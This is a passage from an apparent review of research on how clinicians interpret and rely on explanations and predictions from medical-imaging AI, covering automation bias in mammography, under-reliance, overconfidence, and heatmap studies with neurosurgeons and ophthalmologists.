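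One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model. Participants judged two statements about the model. One could be checked against the chart, and they judged it correctly 68% of the time. The other was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the chart shows the size of each measurement's influence but not its direction. Participants did much worse on statements that an explanation couldn't confirm or refute. They did best on these with counterfactual explanations, which say what change would have led to a different prediction, but even then they chose "cannot infer" only 39% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

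People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. Doing well on the statements that the explanations settled did not predict doing well on the statements they left open. A test limited to what an explanation shows would therefore miss the more dangerous mistake of drawing conclusions that the explanation doesn't support.

None of the explanations was a heatmap and the participants were not clinicians, but the method would transfer easily. For a Grad-CAM heatmap that is red over the top of a lung, a test could include these statements:

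| Statement | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The red area contributed to the model's score for pneumothorax. | True |
| The model detected the edge of a collapsed lung in the red area. | Cannot infer |
| The model found no evidence against pneumothorax in the uncoloured areas. | Cannot infer |
| The model is more confident about this X-ray than about one with a paler heatmap. | Cannot infer |

A real test would need more statements whose correct answer is "true" or "false", since someone who always answered "cannot infer" would get three of these four right. A good score would show that the clinician knows what can and cannot be inferred from a heatmap, but not whether they know how often the model is right when the heatmap looks odd, or whether they remember this during a busy shift.

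### Checking the explanation before testing the clinician

Comprehension questions need an answer key, which researchers often don't have. For example, a program that explains its predictions with prototypes may put a box around part of an X-ray and display a similar patch from its training images, but the network's features often draw on a much wider area than the box. If a clinician says that the model relied on what is in the box, researchers can't score that answer unless someone has tested whether it did.

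Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey covering work up to November 2026, recommend evaluating such explanations at five levels:

1. If the model also uses information other than prototypes, how much does the prediction change when the prototypes are switched off?
2. Does the image match the prototype less well when the highlighted region is removed?
3. Does the prediction change when the prototype is removed?
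4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanations than with the predictions alone?

The first three levels test the model, and the second and third also provide many of the correct answers needed to score clinicians' judgments about its explanations. For example, if removing a prototype leaves the prediction unchanged, a clinician who thinks the prototype drove the prediction is mistaken, however convincing the match looks.

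Few researchers have done these tests. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed closely, 26 offer explanations based on image parts or whole cases. Only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful, for example by removing the most important parts of a brain scan first and checking how the prediction changes. None of them covers both the second and third levels. Two papers test the explanations with people. One is the fetal-age study by Nicolson and colleagues, and the other tests them with only a medical student and a non-expert.

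### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, the researcher hides the model's prediction and asks the clinician to guess it. Doshi-Velez and Kim described a version in which people see the input and its explanation. In another version, people study the model's behaviour on some images and then predict its output for new ones. *Fool Me Once?* points out that a model would be completely transparent to someone who could correctly predict its output for every new image.

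The result should be compared with a baseline, because a clinician can do fairly well by diagnosing the patient and assuming the model will agree. Suppose a radiologist is right about pneumothorax in 85% of cases, the model is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. The radiologist's own diagnosis will then match the model's output in 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of cases, even if the radiologist knows nothing about the model. The most informative images are those the model gets wrong, since predicting its answer there requires some knowledge of how it differs from a radiologist.

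The explanation can also reveal the answer. A written explanation that mentions "air around the lung" describes pneumothorax, so a correct guess shows only that the clinician understood the text. Researchers can avoid this by testing clinicians on new images without explanations.

Scoring above the baseline on forward simulation is good evidence that a clinician knows what the model tends to do, but not that they know when it is wrong. The test is also hard to use in radiology. *Fool Me Once?* describes it as suited to simplified problems, whereas radiological predictions are highly nuanced and their explanations are complex and specific to each finding. The paper also cites Hase and colleagues' finding that people's preferences among explanations don't correlate with how well they can predict a model's behaviour.

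### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Error detection is closer to what clinicians do, because they see the prediction and must decide whether to believe it. HIVE (2022), an early benchmark for visual explanations, tested this with members of the public, using photographs of birds and other everyday subjects. Participants tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations gave them little help in telling which predictions were correct.

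*Fool Me Once?*, by Maxime Kayser and colleagues, reports a much larger test than most with clinical participants. The 85 doctors and medical students had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays, with some information about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI. They said whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present, in effect judging whether the AI was right.

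Participants received 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed each set came from a different model, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time.

Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and separately rated how factually correct its explanation was, from 1 to 7. The two can differ because an explanation may accurately describe a shadow on the lung even when the suggestion based on it is wrong. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation shows what the model used, because a heatmap over the wrong part of the chest may still be faithful.

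Explanations of wrong suggestions tended to be less sound, so a simple comparison would mix up the two effects. Kayser and colleagues separated them with a mixed model, a regression that also allows for differences between participants and between images. Let *A* be 1 if the suggestion is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *E* be the explanation's rating, shifted to run from −3 to 3. Then

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*A* + (γ + δ*A* + ε*E* + ζ*AE*) + *u* + *v*

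The coefficients in brackets have separate values for each type of explanation, and the terms with *E* drop out when no explanation is shown. The last two terms are the participant's skill (*u*) and the image's difficulty (*v*). For a given type of explanation, a one-point increase in soundness changes the log-odds by ε when the AI is wrong and by ε + ζ when it is right. This model fitted the answers significantly better than one without the explanation ratings and the interactions.

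### What happened in each combination

The researchers split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations of prediction and explanation.

| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Example | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less sound ("revealing") | A partly collapsed lung that was not there | In this example, explanations made accuracy higher than with the suggestion alone |
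| Wrong | Sounder ("misleading") | Bleeding into the air sacs that was not there | With text, they were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation |
| Right | Less sound ("confusing") | Inhaled food or fluid | With text, accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with both |
| Right | Sounder ("convincing") | Pneumonia | In this example, accuracy was high, especially with text |

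Text explanations seem to have made participants more willing to agree with the AI, whatever the quality of the explanation. Participants agreed 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Across all wrong suggestions, however, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps alone and 7.3 points lower than with both.

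Participants responded more to the quality of the heatmaps. When soundness and correctness did not match, as in the "misleading" and "confusing" cases, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. Showing both explanations reduced it by 3.9 points, but this drop was not quite statistically significant.

When they did match, accuracy was 76.5% with text alone and 7.1 points higher with text and heatmaps together. Accuracy with both was also 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone and 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, although the paper elsewhere gives the last difference as 4.3 points. Over all the cases, these gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions.

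The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. The researchers spread the explanation ratings as evenly as they could. In a hospital where unsound explanations mostly accompany wrong predictions, paying attention to soundness would help more often than it hurt.

Participants' opinions of the explanations did not match their performance with them. On average, they ranked text first and heatmaps last, and they judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text. They spent 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

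### Scoring a clinician with a two-by-two design

These four combinations could form the basis of a test for individual clinicians. A study would include equal numbers of right predictions with sound and unsound heatmaps, and wrong predictions with sound and unsound heatmaps. It would then calculate the error-catching rate *h* and the false-override rate *m* separately for the two kinds of heatmap. Take a radiologist with these results:

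| | Sound heatmap | Unsound heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overridden (*h*) | 40% | 80% |
| Right predictions overridden (*m*) | 5% | 25% |
| *d*′ | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The *d*′ values are nearly equal, so the radiologist tells right predictions from wrong ones about equally well with either kind. But she overrides far more readily when the heatmap is unsound. The size of this shift is

shift = ½ {[*z*(*h*ᵤ) − *z*(*h*ₛ)] + [*z*(*m*ᵤ) − *z*(*m*ₛ)]} ≈ 1.0

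where the subscripts u and s stand for unsound and sound. A radiologist who ignored the heatmap would have a shift of zero.

Whether a shift of 1.0 is too large depends on how often unsound heatmaps accompany wrong predictions in practice. Return to the program that is right 90% of the time, with a sensible heatmap for 95% of its right predictions and 80% of its wrong ones. The odds that a prediction is wrong are then (0.95/0.05) × (0.20/0.80) = 4.75 times as high with an odd heatmap as with a sensible one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, and if the heatmap adds information independent of the radiologist's own reading, the ideal shift is

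ln(4.75) / *d*′ ≈ 1.56 / 1.45 ≈ 1.1

This radiologist therefore gives the heatmap about the right weight. With a shift of 2, she would be reading too much into it.

Adding predictions without heatmaps would show how much of the shift comes from sensible heatmaps and how much from odd ones. Compared with no heatmap, a sensible heatmap from this program should make a radiologist only slightly less ready to override the prediction (a shift of about 0.1), while an odd one should make her much more ready (about 1.0). A radiologist could have the right total shift and still be too reassured by sensible heatmaps and not worried enough by odd ones.

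Using equal numbers of each combination of prediction (right or wrong) and heatmap (sensible or odd) makes the rates easier to estimate, but the combinations are not equally common in practice. On the balanced set, the radiologist catches 60% of errors and overrides 15% of right predictions. Weighting the rates for each combination by how common it is in practice lowers these figures to 48% and 6%, because most of the program's errors come with sensible heatmaps. In a balanced set, odd heatmaps are also as common with right predictions as with wrong ones, and participants might notice this if they received feedback. They should therefore practise on a realistic mix first, then take the test without feedback.

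With 20 images in each combination, one clinician's score would be imprecise. For example, a rate of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. A mixed model like the one in *Fool Me Once?* could estimate the shift for a group more precisely.

### Making better decisions

The most demanding test is whether clinicians make better decisions with an explanation than with the prediction alone. This is the fifth level of the scheme for prototypes. The fetal-age study is the only one in that survey to have run this test with clinicians, and it found no significant benefit.

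Clinicians can also benefit from a model while using it poorly. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), a study of 87 optometrists, explainable AI improved decisions about whom to refer for glaucoma, but the optometrists with AI still did worse than the AI alone. For a yes-or-no decision, this means they overrode more right predictions than wrong ones.

Patients need better decisions, but better decisions don't prove that clinicians understood the explanation. If a program is more accurate than the clinicians who use it, a fluent written explanation could improve their decisions just by persuading them to accept every prediction. They would then catch none of the program's errors.

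## What happens when clinicians misjudge the predictions

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale. Higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer, and the category helps doctors decide what to do next, such as whether to take a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong advice affects the category radiologists choose. Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system.

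In one study, 27 radiologists categorised 50 mammograms with the help of what was supposedly an AI system, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
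| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the study's journal, describes these differences as falls in accuracy. But the two columns cover different mammograms, and the radiologists did not read either set without advice. If the wrongly advised mammograms were harder, part of the gap would have existed anyway. Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. The three groups were within three percentage points of each other when the advice was right and 26 points apart when it was wrong, so correct advice masked a difference in skill.

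The table also shows some under-reliance. Radiologists who gave a wrong category when the suggestion was right must have overridden it, so the false-override rate *m* was about 20% for the inexperienced group and 18% for the very experienced one. The error-catching rate *h* was at least 20% for the inexperienced group and 46% for the very experienced one, and could be higher because a radiologist may replace one wrong category with another. The inexperienced radiologists may therefore have been no more likely to override a wrong suggestion than a right one.

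The AI's suggestions were correct for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. If the radiologists' accuracy when given correct suggestions holds for those 28, the inexperienced group categorised about 62% of the 40 correctly and the very experienced group about 71%.

### What the first ten suggestions taught

A radiologist who recognised that the first ten suggestions were right had good reason to expect the others to be right too. Someone who starts out considering every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after ten successes in a row, expect the system to be right 11/12 of the time, or about 92%. The suggestions for the next 40 mammograms were right 70% of the time. A system with 70% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time.

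This difference is enough to reverse the best policy. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time unaided, and treat each disagreement with the system as a choice between two categories. If their errors are independent, a system with 92% accuracy would be right in 74% of the disagreements, so the radiologist should usually defer to it. A system with 70% accuracy would be right in only 37% of them, so the radiologist should usually keep their own answer. Even a careful radiologist could therefore have learned the wrong policy from the first ten mammograms and applied it to the next 40.

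We can't tell how much of the over-reliance came from this opening run, because no group started with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions. The radiologists could still check the system's accuracy during the experiment by comparing each suggestion with the image, and the very experienced group caught many more of the errors. But the system was invented, so its mistakes had no natural pattern. With a real program, a radiologist might learn that it makes more mistakes on a particular kind of tissue, whereas here they could catch a wrong suggestion only by reading the mammogram well.

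The display also included a heatmap, which radiologists could turn off. The results don't isolate the effect of the suggested category, because the heatmap may also have swayed the radiologists.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

Wrong advice can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer or to see disease in a healthy patient. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Their average bias score on these cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced one. In a clinic, following such a suggestion could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

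*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a comparison that the mammography experiment lacks, in which nine readers assessed 20 scans both with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and MR angiography is a scan of the blood vessels. The AI marked some harmless variations, such as an artery that divides and rejoins.

Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without AI, but 7 of 30 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This is better evidence that the marks changed readers' judgments, because it compares the same kind of reading with and without AI. But there were only nine readers, so each experience group was tiny, and one unusually confident expert could have caused much of the difference between groups.

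Clinicians may miss a cancer because they don't look closely enough. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated less often on these cases and spent less time looking at them.

This makes the error hard to correct with a warning to "trust your own judgement". Radiologists can weigh a suspicious mass against the AI's negative result only if they have noticed the mass, and they may have barely looked at that part of the breast. In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive-care physicians looked more at the AI screen when its advice was dangerous. That advice looked strange, whereas a false negative looks just like the many correct negatives.

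### A liver-cancer model with its own errors

The mammography suggestions were made up, but real models also lead clinicians to make mistakes. In one experiment, 11 pathologists used a deep-learning assistant to tell hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, two kinds of primary liver cancer, on microscope slides. The model's accuracy was 84.2% on an independent test set of 80 slides.

The model's assistance multiplied the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the model was right and by 0.25 when it was wrong. Both effects appeared at every level of experience and for both easy and hard cases. Assistance did not significantly change the average accuracy of the 11 pathologists, but it did significantly improve accuracy among the nine who fell into well-defined experience groups.

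For example, suppose a pathologist would be right 80% of the time unaided, which is odds of 4 to 1. Right advice would raise this to about 94%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 50%. The loss is about twice as large as the gain because the pathologist already gets most slides right and has little room to improve. For this pathologist, the model would have to be right about two-thirds of the time for the gains to offset the losses.

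The pathologists did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. This isn't itself a mistake, because the same will happen to anyone who gives a model any weight. These averages, like the average weight of advice in the fetal-age study, can't show whether the pathologists relied on the model in the right cases.

### Giving the predictions too little weight

Radiologists can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and patients' histories. The histories improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so.

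Compared with a Bayesian, an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen in the image, even though the two overlapped.

A simple equation shows how these mistakes interact. Let *p* be the radiologist's own probability of disease, *P* the probability after seeing the prediction, and *E* the strength of the evidence that the prediction provides. Then

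log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *bE*

A Bayesian radiologist sets *b* to 1 and counts in *E* only what the prediction adds to their own reading. A radiologist who underweights the AI uses a *b* below 1. One who ignores the overlap between the prediction and their own reading counts too much in *E*, because *p* already includes some of the same evidence.

Suppose half the patients have a pneumothorax and the radiologist and the model are equally accurate. Suppose also that the evidence each gets from the X-ray is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between the radiologist's evidence and the model's. The radiologist alone puts the probability of a pneumothorax at 80%. The table gives the correct combined probability and the probability the radiologist would reach after making one or both mistakes.

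| Model's probability | Correct combination | Ignoring the overlap | Ignoring the overlap and halving the AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% | 31% | 57% |

When the model agrees, the radiologist becomes too confident even though she gives it only half weight. When it disagrees, she still thinks a pneumothorax is more likely than not, although the evidence now makes it less likely than not. The same person can therefore be too reassured by a model's agreement and adjust too little when it disagrees.

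AI output can falsely reassure clinicians without changing their diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more. Seeing a missed finding gives a resident new evidence from the image, but agreement from a program that analysed the same image may add very little.

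Doctors can also miss a large potential gain from AI in other tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Under-reliance may partly explain the small gain, but the physicians might also have asked GPT-4 poor questions and so never seen answers as good as those it gave alone.

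### Overconfidence on hard X-rays

A clinician who knows exactly how accurate a model is can still misjudge when to follow it if they are wrong about their own ability. Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion led a study of this kind of self-assessment, published in *Radiology*. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other medical professionals, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, judged whether 48 bone X-rays of varying difficulty showed a tumour or normal bone, according to *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, a Hebrew news report (Gueta, 2026).

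On the hard cases, participants were right about 37% of the time but were about 80% confident. Random guessing between the two answers would be right about 50% of the time, so these X-rays seem to have been misleading, not just unclear. A tumour may have looked like healthy bone, or the reverse. Part of the gap between confidence and accuracy could also come from how the researchers identified the hard cases. If they chose those that most people got wrong, accuracy would necessarily be low.

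The study concerned people's own readings, not AI advice, but its figures show how overconfidence could lead to under-reliance. Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree on one of the hard X-rays, and the model is right 75% of the time on such images. If the radiologist really had an 80% chance of being right, the model would be right in 43% of such disagreements, and overruling it would make sense. At the actual 37%, the model would be right in 84% of them, so overruling it would be the wrong choice even if the radiologist knew the model's accuracy perfectly.

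These figures again assume independent errors, but the model may make more errors on the hard X-rays too. If it was also right on only 37% of them, it would be right in just half of the disagreements. A radiologist therefore needs to know both that an image is hard and whether the model tends to get such images wrong.

The gap between confidence and accuracy isn't always so large. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* reports overconfidence at every stage of training, with medical students the worst calibrated. But on ten melanoma cases, participants were right 62.8% of the time and 69.2% confident, a gap of about six points. In 12.1% of the melanoma readings, they still missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing. Someone who is that sure a mole is harmless may not ask a model or a colleague for a second opinion.

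### Who is misled, and who benefits

Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly against wrong advice. The most experienced mammography readers still chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast-imaging simulation with manipulated cases, in which ordinary AI advice produced automation bias in 41.7% of cases among the least experienced readers and 30.0% among the most experienced.

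AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a similar result for real model errors. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with advice from language models. Readers with more expertise had roughly half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. More confident readers also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but the association was weaker. The researchers could not assign expertise at random, so experts may have differed from the other readers in ways besides their knowledge of chest images.

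Inexperienced readers may also know that their skill is limited. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports that the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were less confident in their own ratings. It's reasonable for less skilled readers to rely more on a good system, but these radiologists relied on this one as if it were much better than it was.

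Unlike some other experiments, the mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* found that neither experience of mammography nor experience with AI made a significant difference to radiologists' average error. The average error was 0.05 for readers with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with a lot, but the standard deviations were above 0.8. Choices of too high and too low a category therefore seem to have cancelled each other out, which would make the average a poor measure of how often readers were wrong.

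Whether a clinician benefits from AI assistance depends on more than resisting wrong advice. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much assistance helped, and radiologists who did worse unaided did not consistently gain more. However, AI errors had a strong negative effect on the radiologists' performance.

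This is compatible with the finding that novices are easier to mislead. Suppose right advice raises a novice's accuracy by 15 percentage points and an expert's by 3, while wrong advice lowers the novice's by 60 and the expert's by 12. If the model is right 80% of the time, neither gains anything on average, because 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 60 = 0 and 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0. Experience strongly affects how they respond to right and wrong advice, but not how much they benefit overall. With a more accurate model, the novice would gain more than the expert.

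Regression to the mean can also distort estimates of who benefits from AI. Some radiologists do badly on a set of cases without AI partly through bad luck, and they will tend to do better on the next set whether or not they use AI. If researchers attribute this improvement to the AI, they will conclude that weak readers benefit most.

A hospital that gives a program only to junior staff, because it expects them to benefit most, could also be giving it to the readers least protected from its errors. It would be better to decide based on how junior staff perform with that program, measured separately for cases where the program was right and cases where it was wrong.

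### From experiments to hospitals

The mammography experiment is strong evidence that radiologists can follow wrong suggestions, but its figures can't be used to estimate how often they do so at work, because the researchers invented the advice and made 30% of it wrong after the first set of mammograms. Sánchez classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning that researchers should use it to generate hypotheses, not to settle them.

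How often the AI is wrong affects which mistakes matter most. At the inexperienced radiologists' error rates, 100 mammograms with suggestions that were right 70% of the time would produce about 24 errors on cases with wrong suggestions and 14 on cases with right ones. If the suggestions were right 95% of the time and the radiologists' error rates stayed the same, those figures would be about 4 and 19, so most errors would come from overriding correct suggestions. Some of those overrides might be harmless differences of one category. Still, an experiment with many wrong suggestions can make over-reliance look like the main problem even when under-reliance would cause more errors with a more accurate AI.

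The radiologists probably wouldn't behave the same way, however. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of mammography screening, standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. If a program missed a tenth of the cancers in that population, a radiologist would see one of its false negatives in about 2,000 mammograms. Months could pass between them, and the radiologist might not learn about a missed cancer until much later, if at all. Radiologists who see errors so rarely may be less wary. An enriched study could therefore exaggerate the number of errors that over-reliance causes while underestimating how likely a radiologist is to miss each of the program's errors.

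Studies with real models, such as the liver-cancer experiment and the work on chest X-rays by Agarwal and Yu, avoid invented mistakes. But their participants still knew they were in an experiment, and the diagnoses they made did not determine anyone's treatment. In practice, doctors might check more carefully because they would be responsible for a missed cancer, or less carefully because other patients are waiting.

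Good results in practice don't rule out the failures seen in experiments. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, significantly more than standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. But a detection rate combines the cancers AI helped radiologists find with any it led them to miss. A programme could find many more cancers overall even if its radiologists followed most of the model's wrong predictions.

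Few studies collect the data needed to separate the two. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported positive results on their chosen outcomes. Relatively few examined patient outcomes or calibration. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports, which can show that a radiologist trusts a program but not whether that trust falls when the program is wrong.

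## What happens when clinicians misread the explanations

Research on visual explanations also relies heavily on clinicians' opinions, which are mostly favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the 2026 review of 51 studies, sorted results by what researchers measured. In this table, "safety" means whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically.

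| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six studies explicitly tested safety, and their results conflict. One of the negative results is hard to interpret. Bergomi and colleagues found that ten clinicians complied with 86% of an AI's predictions. The review describes this figure in one place as compliance across all kinds of explanation and in another as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases. If it covers only wrong predictions, the clinicians caught 14% of the errors. If it covers all predictions, that level of compliance could be reasonable, since clinicians should accept most of what an accurate model predicts.

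### Why favourable ratings are weak evidence

The review counts a rise in trust as positive, although more trust is good only if it is warranted. Gallée and colleagues, for example, found that explanations made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. About two-thirds of the reviewed studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

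Some ratings are less favorable than they sound. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, twenty participants gave Grad-CAM heatmaps a "positive" score for usefulness, but "positive" meant three or more out of five, which includes the midpoint of the scale. Another six gave lower scores and worried about cognitive bias and inaccurate explanations.

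*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that experts trusted the model more after seeing its Grad-CAM heatmap in 86.7% of evaluations. The heatmap strongly matched the regions they considered important in 74.7% of cases, so trust probably rose in some cases where the match was weaker. Grad-CAM worked less well with staining artefacts, overlapping cells and complex immature cells, the cases where an expert most needs to check the model. The paper warns that agreement with experts is evidence that a heatmap is plausible, not that it faithfully reflects how the model made its prediction.

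Clinicians can also be wrong about whether they understand an explanation. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists tested on six kinds of AI output often understood less than they thought.

### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

One of the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions comes from an experiment in which heatmaps made almost no difference. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to decide whether the glioma (a type of brain tumour) in each of 25 MRI scans was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The surgeons answered unaided, then with the model's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well.

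Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps, while the model alone scored 88.0%. The rise from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. The review treats the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a benefit of assistance that included explanations, but nearly all of it came from the predictions.

After seeing the model's prediction, the surgeons changed 44 of 759 answers, always to agree with it, and 36 of those changes were right. They changed another 13 answers after seeing the heatmap. Nine of these changes were right, six towards a correct prediction and three away from a wrong one. The other four were wrong, two away from a correct prediction and two towards a wrong one.

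The model got three scans wrong, but one of those errors is doubtful. The tumour looked like a glioblastoma, and the model and all 29 surgeons who read the scan called it one, but the dataset listed it as lower grade. Jin and colleagues suspect a labelling or biopsy error. The following rates, calculated from their figures, exclude that scan.

| Stage | Answers that differ from the model when it is wrong (*h*) | Answers that differ from the model when it is right (*m*) | *d*′ |
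|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | 83% | 14% | 2.0 |
| With the prediction | 70% | 9% | 1.9 |
| With the heatmap | 72% | 8% | 2.0 |

The predictions made surgeons more willing to agree with the model, which raised their accuracy because the model was usually right. Neither the predictions nor the heatmaps made them noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the figures for wrong predictions come from only two scans, so other errors could have given a different result.

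### A warning the surgeons may have missed

These heatmaps might have helped surgeons catch the model's errors. The surgeons rated each one from 0 to 10 for how closely it matched their clinical judgement. The model was wrong on two of the four scans whose heatmaps had the lowest average ratings, and right on the other two. A surgeon who double-checked just those four scans would have re-examined both of the model's undisputed errors.

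This suggests an implausible heatmap was a useful warning, though not a reliable one. The surgeons don't seem to have made much use of it. On one of the two wrongly predicted scans, the share who answered correctly rose from 70% to 77% after they saw the heatmap, and on the other it fell from 70% to 67%. The ratings might also partly reflect disagreement with the predictions, because a surgeon who thinks a prediction is wrong may rate its heatmap lower.

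One of the five surgeons interviewed treated an odd heatmap as "internal validation" that exposed the model's mistakes, and would not trust a prediction based on areas outside the tumour even if it turned out to be right. This puts too much weight on the heatmap, since the lowest-rated one, with an average rating of 3.1, accompanied a correct prediction.

Another surgeon used the heatmaps more carefully. If a heatmap showed him something he had overlooked, he reconsidered and often changed his grade. If it highlighted the features he had already noticed, he usually kept his grade. Several surgeons said the heatmaps were good at drawing attention to a small second tumour. Surgeons can benefit from this without knowing how the model works.

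The surgeons also complained that they couldn't tell what the model had found in the highlighted areas. One concluded that "a picture is never an explanation" after noticing that a heatmap marked part of a tumour but not a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere in the same scan.

It's hard to say whether the heatmaps or the surgeons were at fault. Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image, because it was the most faithful of the 16 methods they tested. To test faithfulness, they removed the features each heatmap ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell compared with removing features at random. SmoothGrad scored 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its heatmaps probably still left out a good deal of what the model used.

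The surgeons saw the model's test results before they began, but the procedure included no practice in reading heatmaps. Jin and colleagues suggest training sessions for future work. The surgeons had also given an answer twice before they saw a heatmap, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The experiment can't separate these possible causes.

The results suggest that if heatmaps are shown only on request, most surgeons would miss any warning a heatmap might contain when they and the model make the same error. Surgeons were more likely to want a heatmap when they disagreed with the model, and about two-thirds wanted one for fewer than 30% of the scans they read. Only 17% wanted one for the doubtful scan, on which everyone agreed with the model.

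### Heatmaps of healthy eyes

An explanation can also help with some patients and do harm with others. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. They worked unaided, with a deep learning model's predicted probabilities for each grade, or with those probabilities and an integrated-gradients heatmap.

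Predictions alone improved accuracy. With heatmaps added, readers became more accurate on eyes with disease but less accurate on eyes without it. Both effects were statistically significant, apparently compared with unaided reading.

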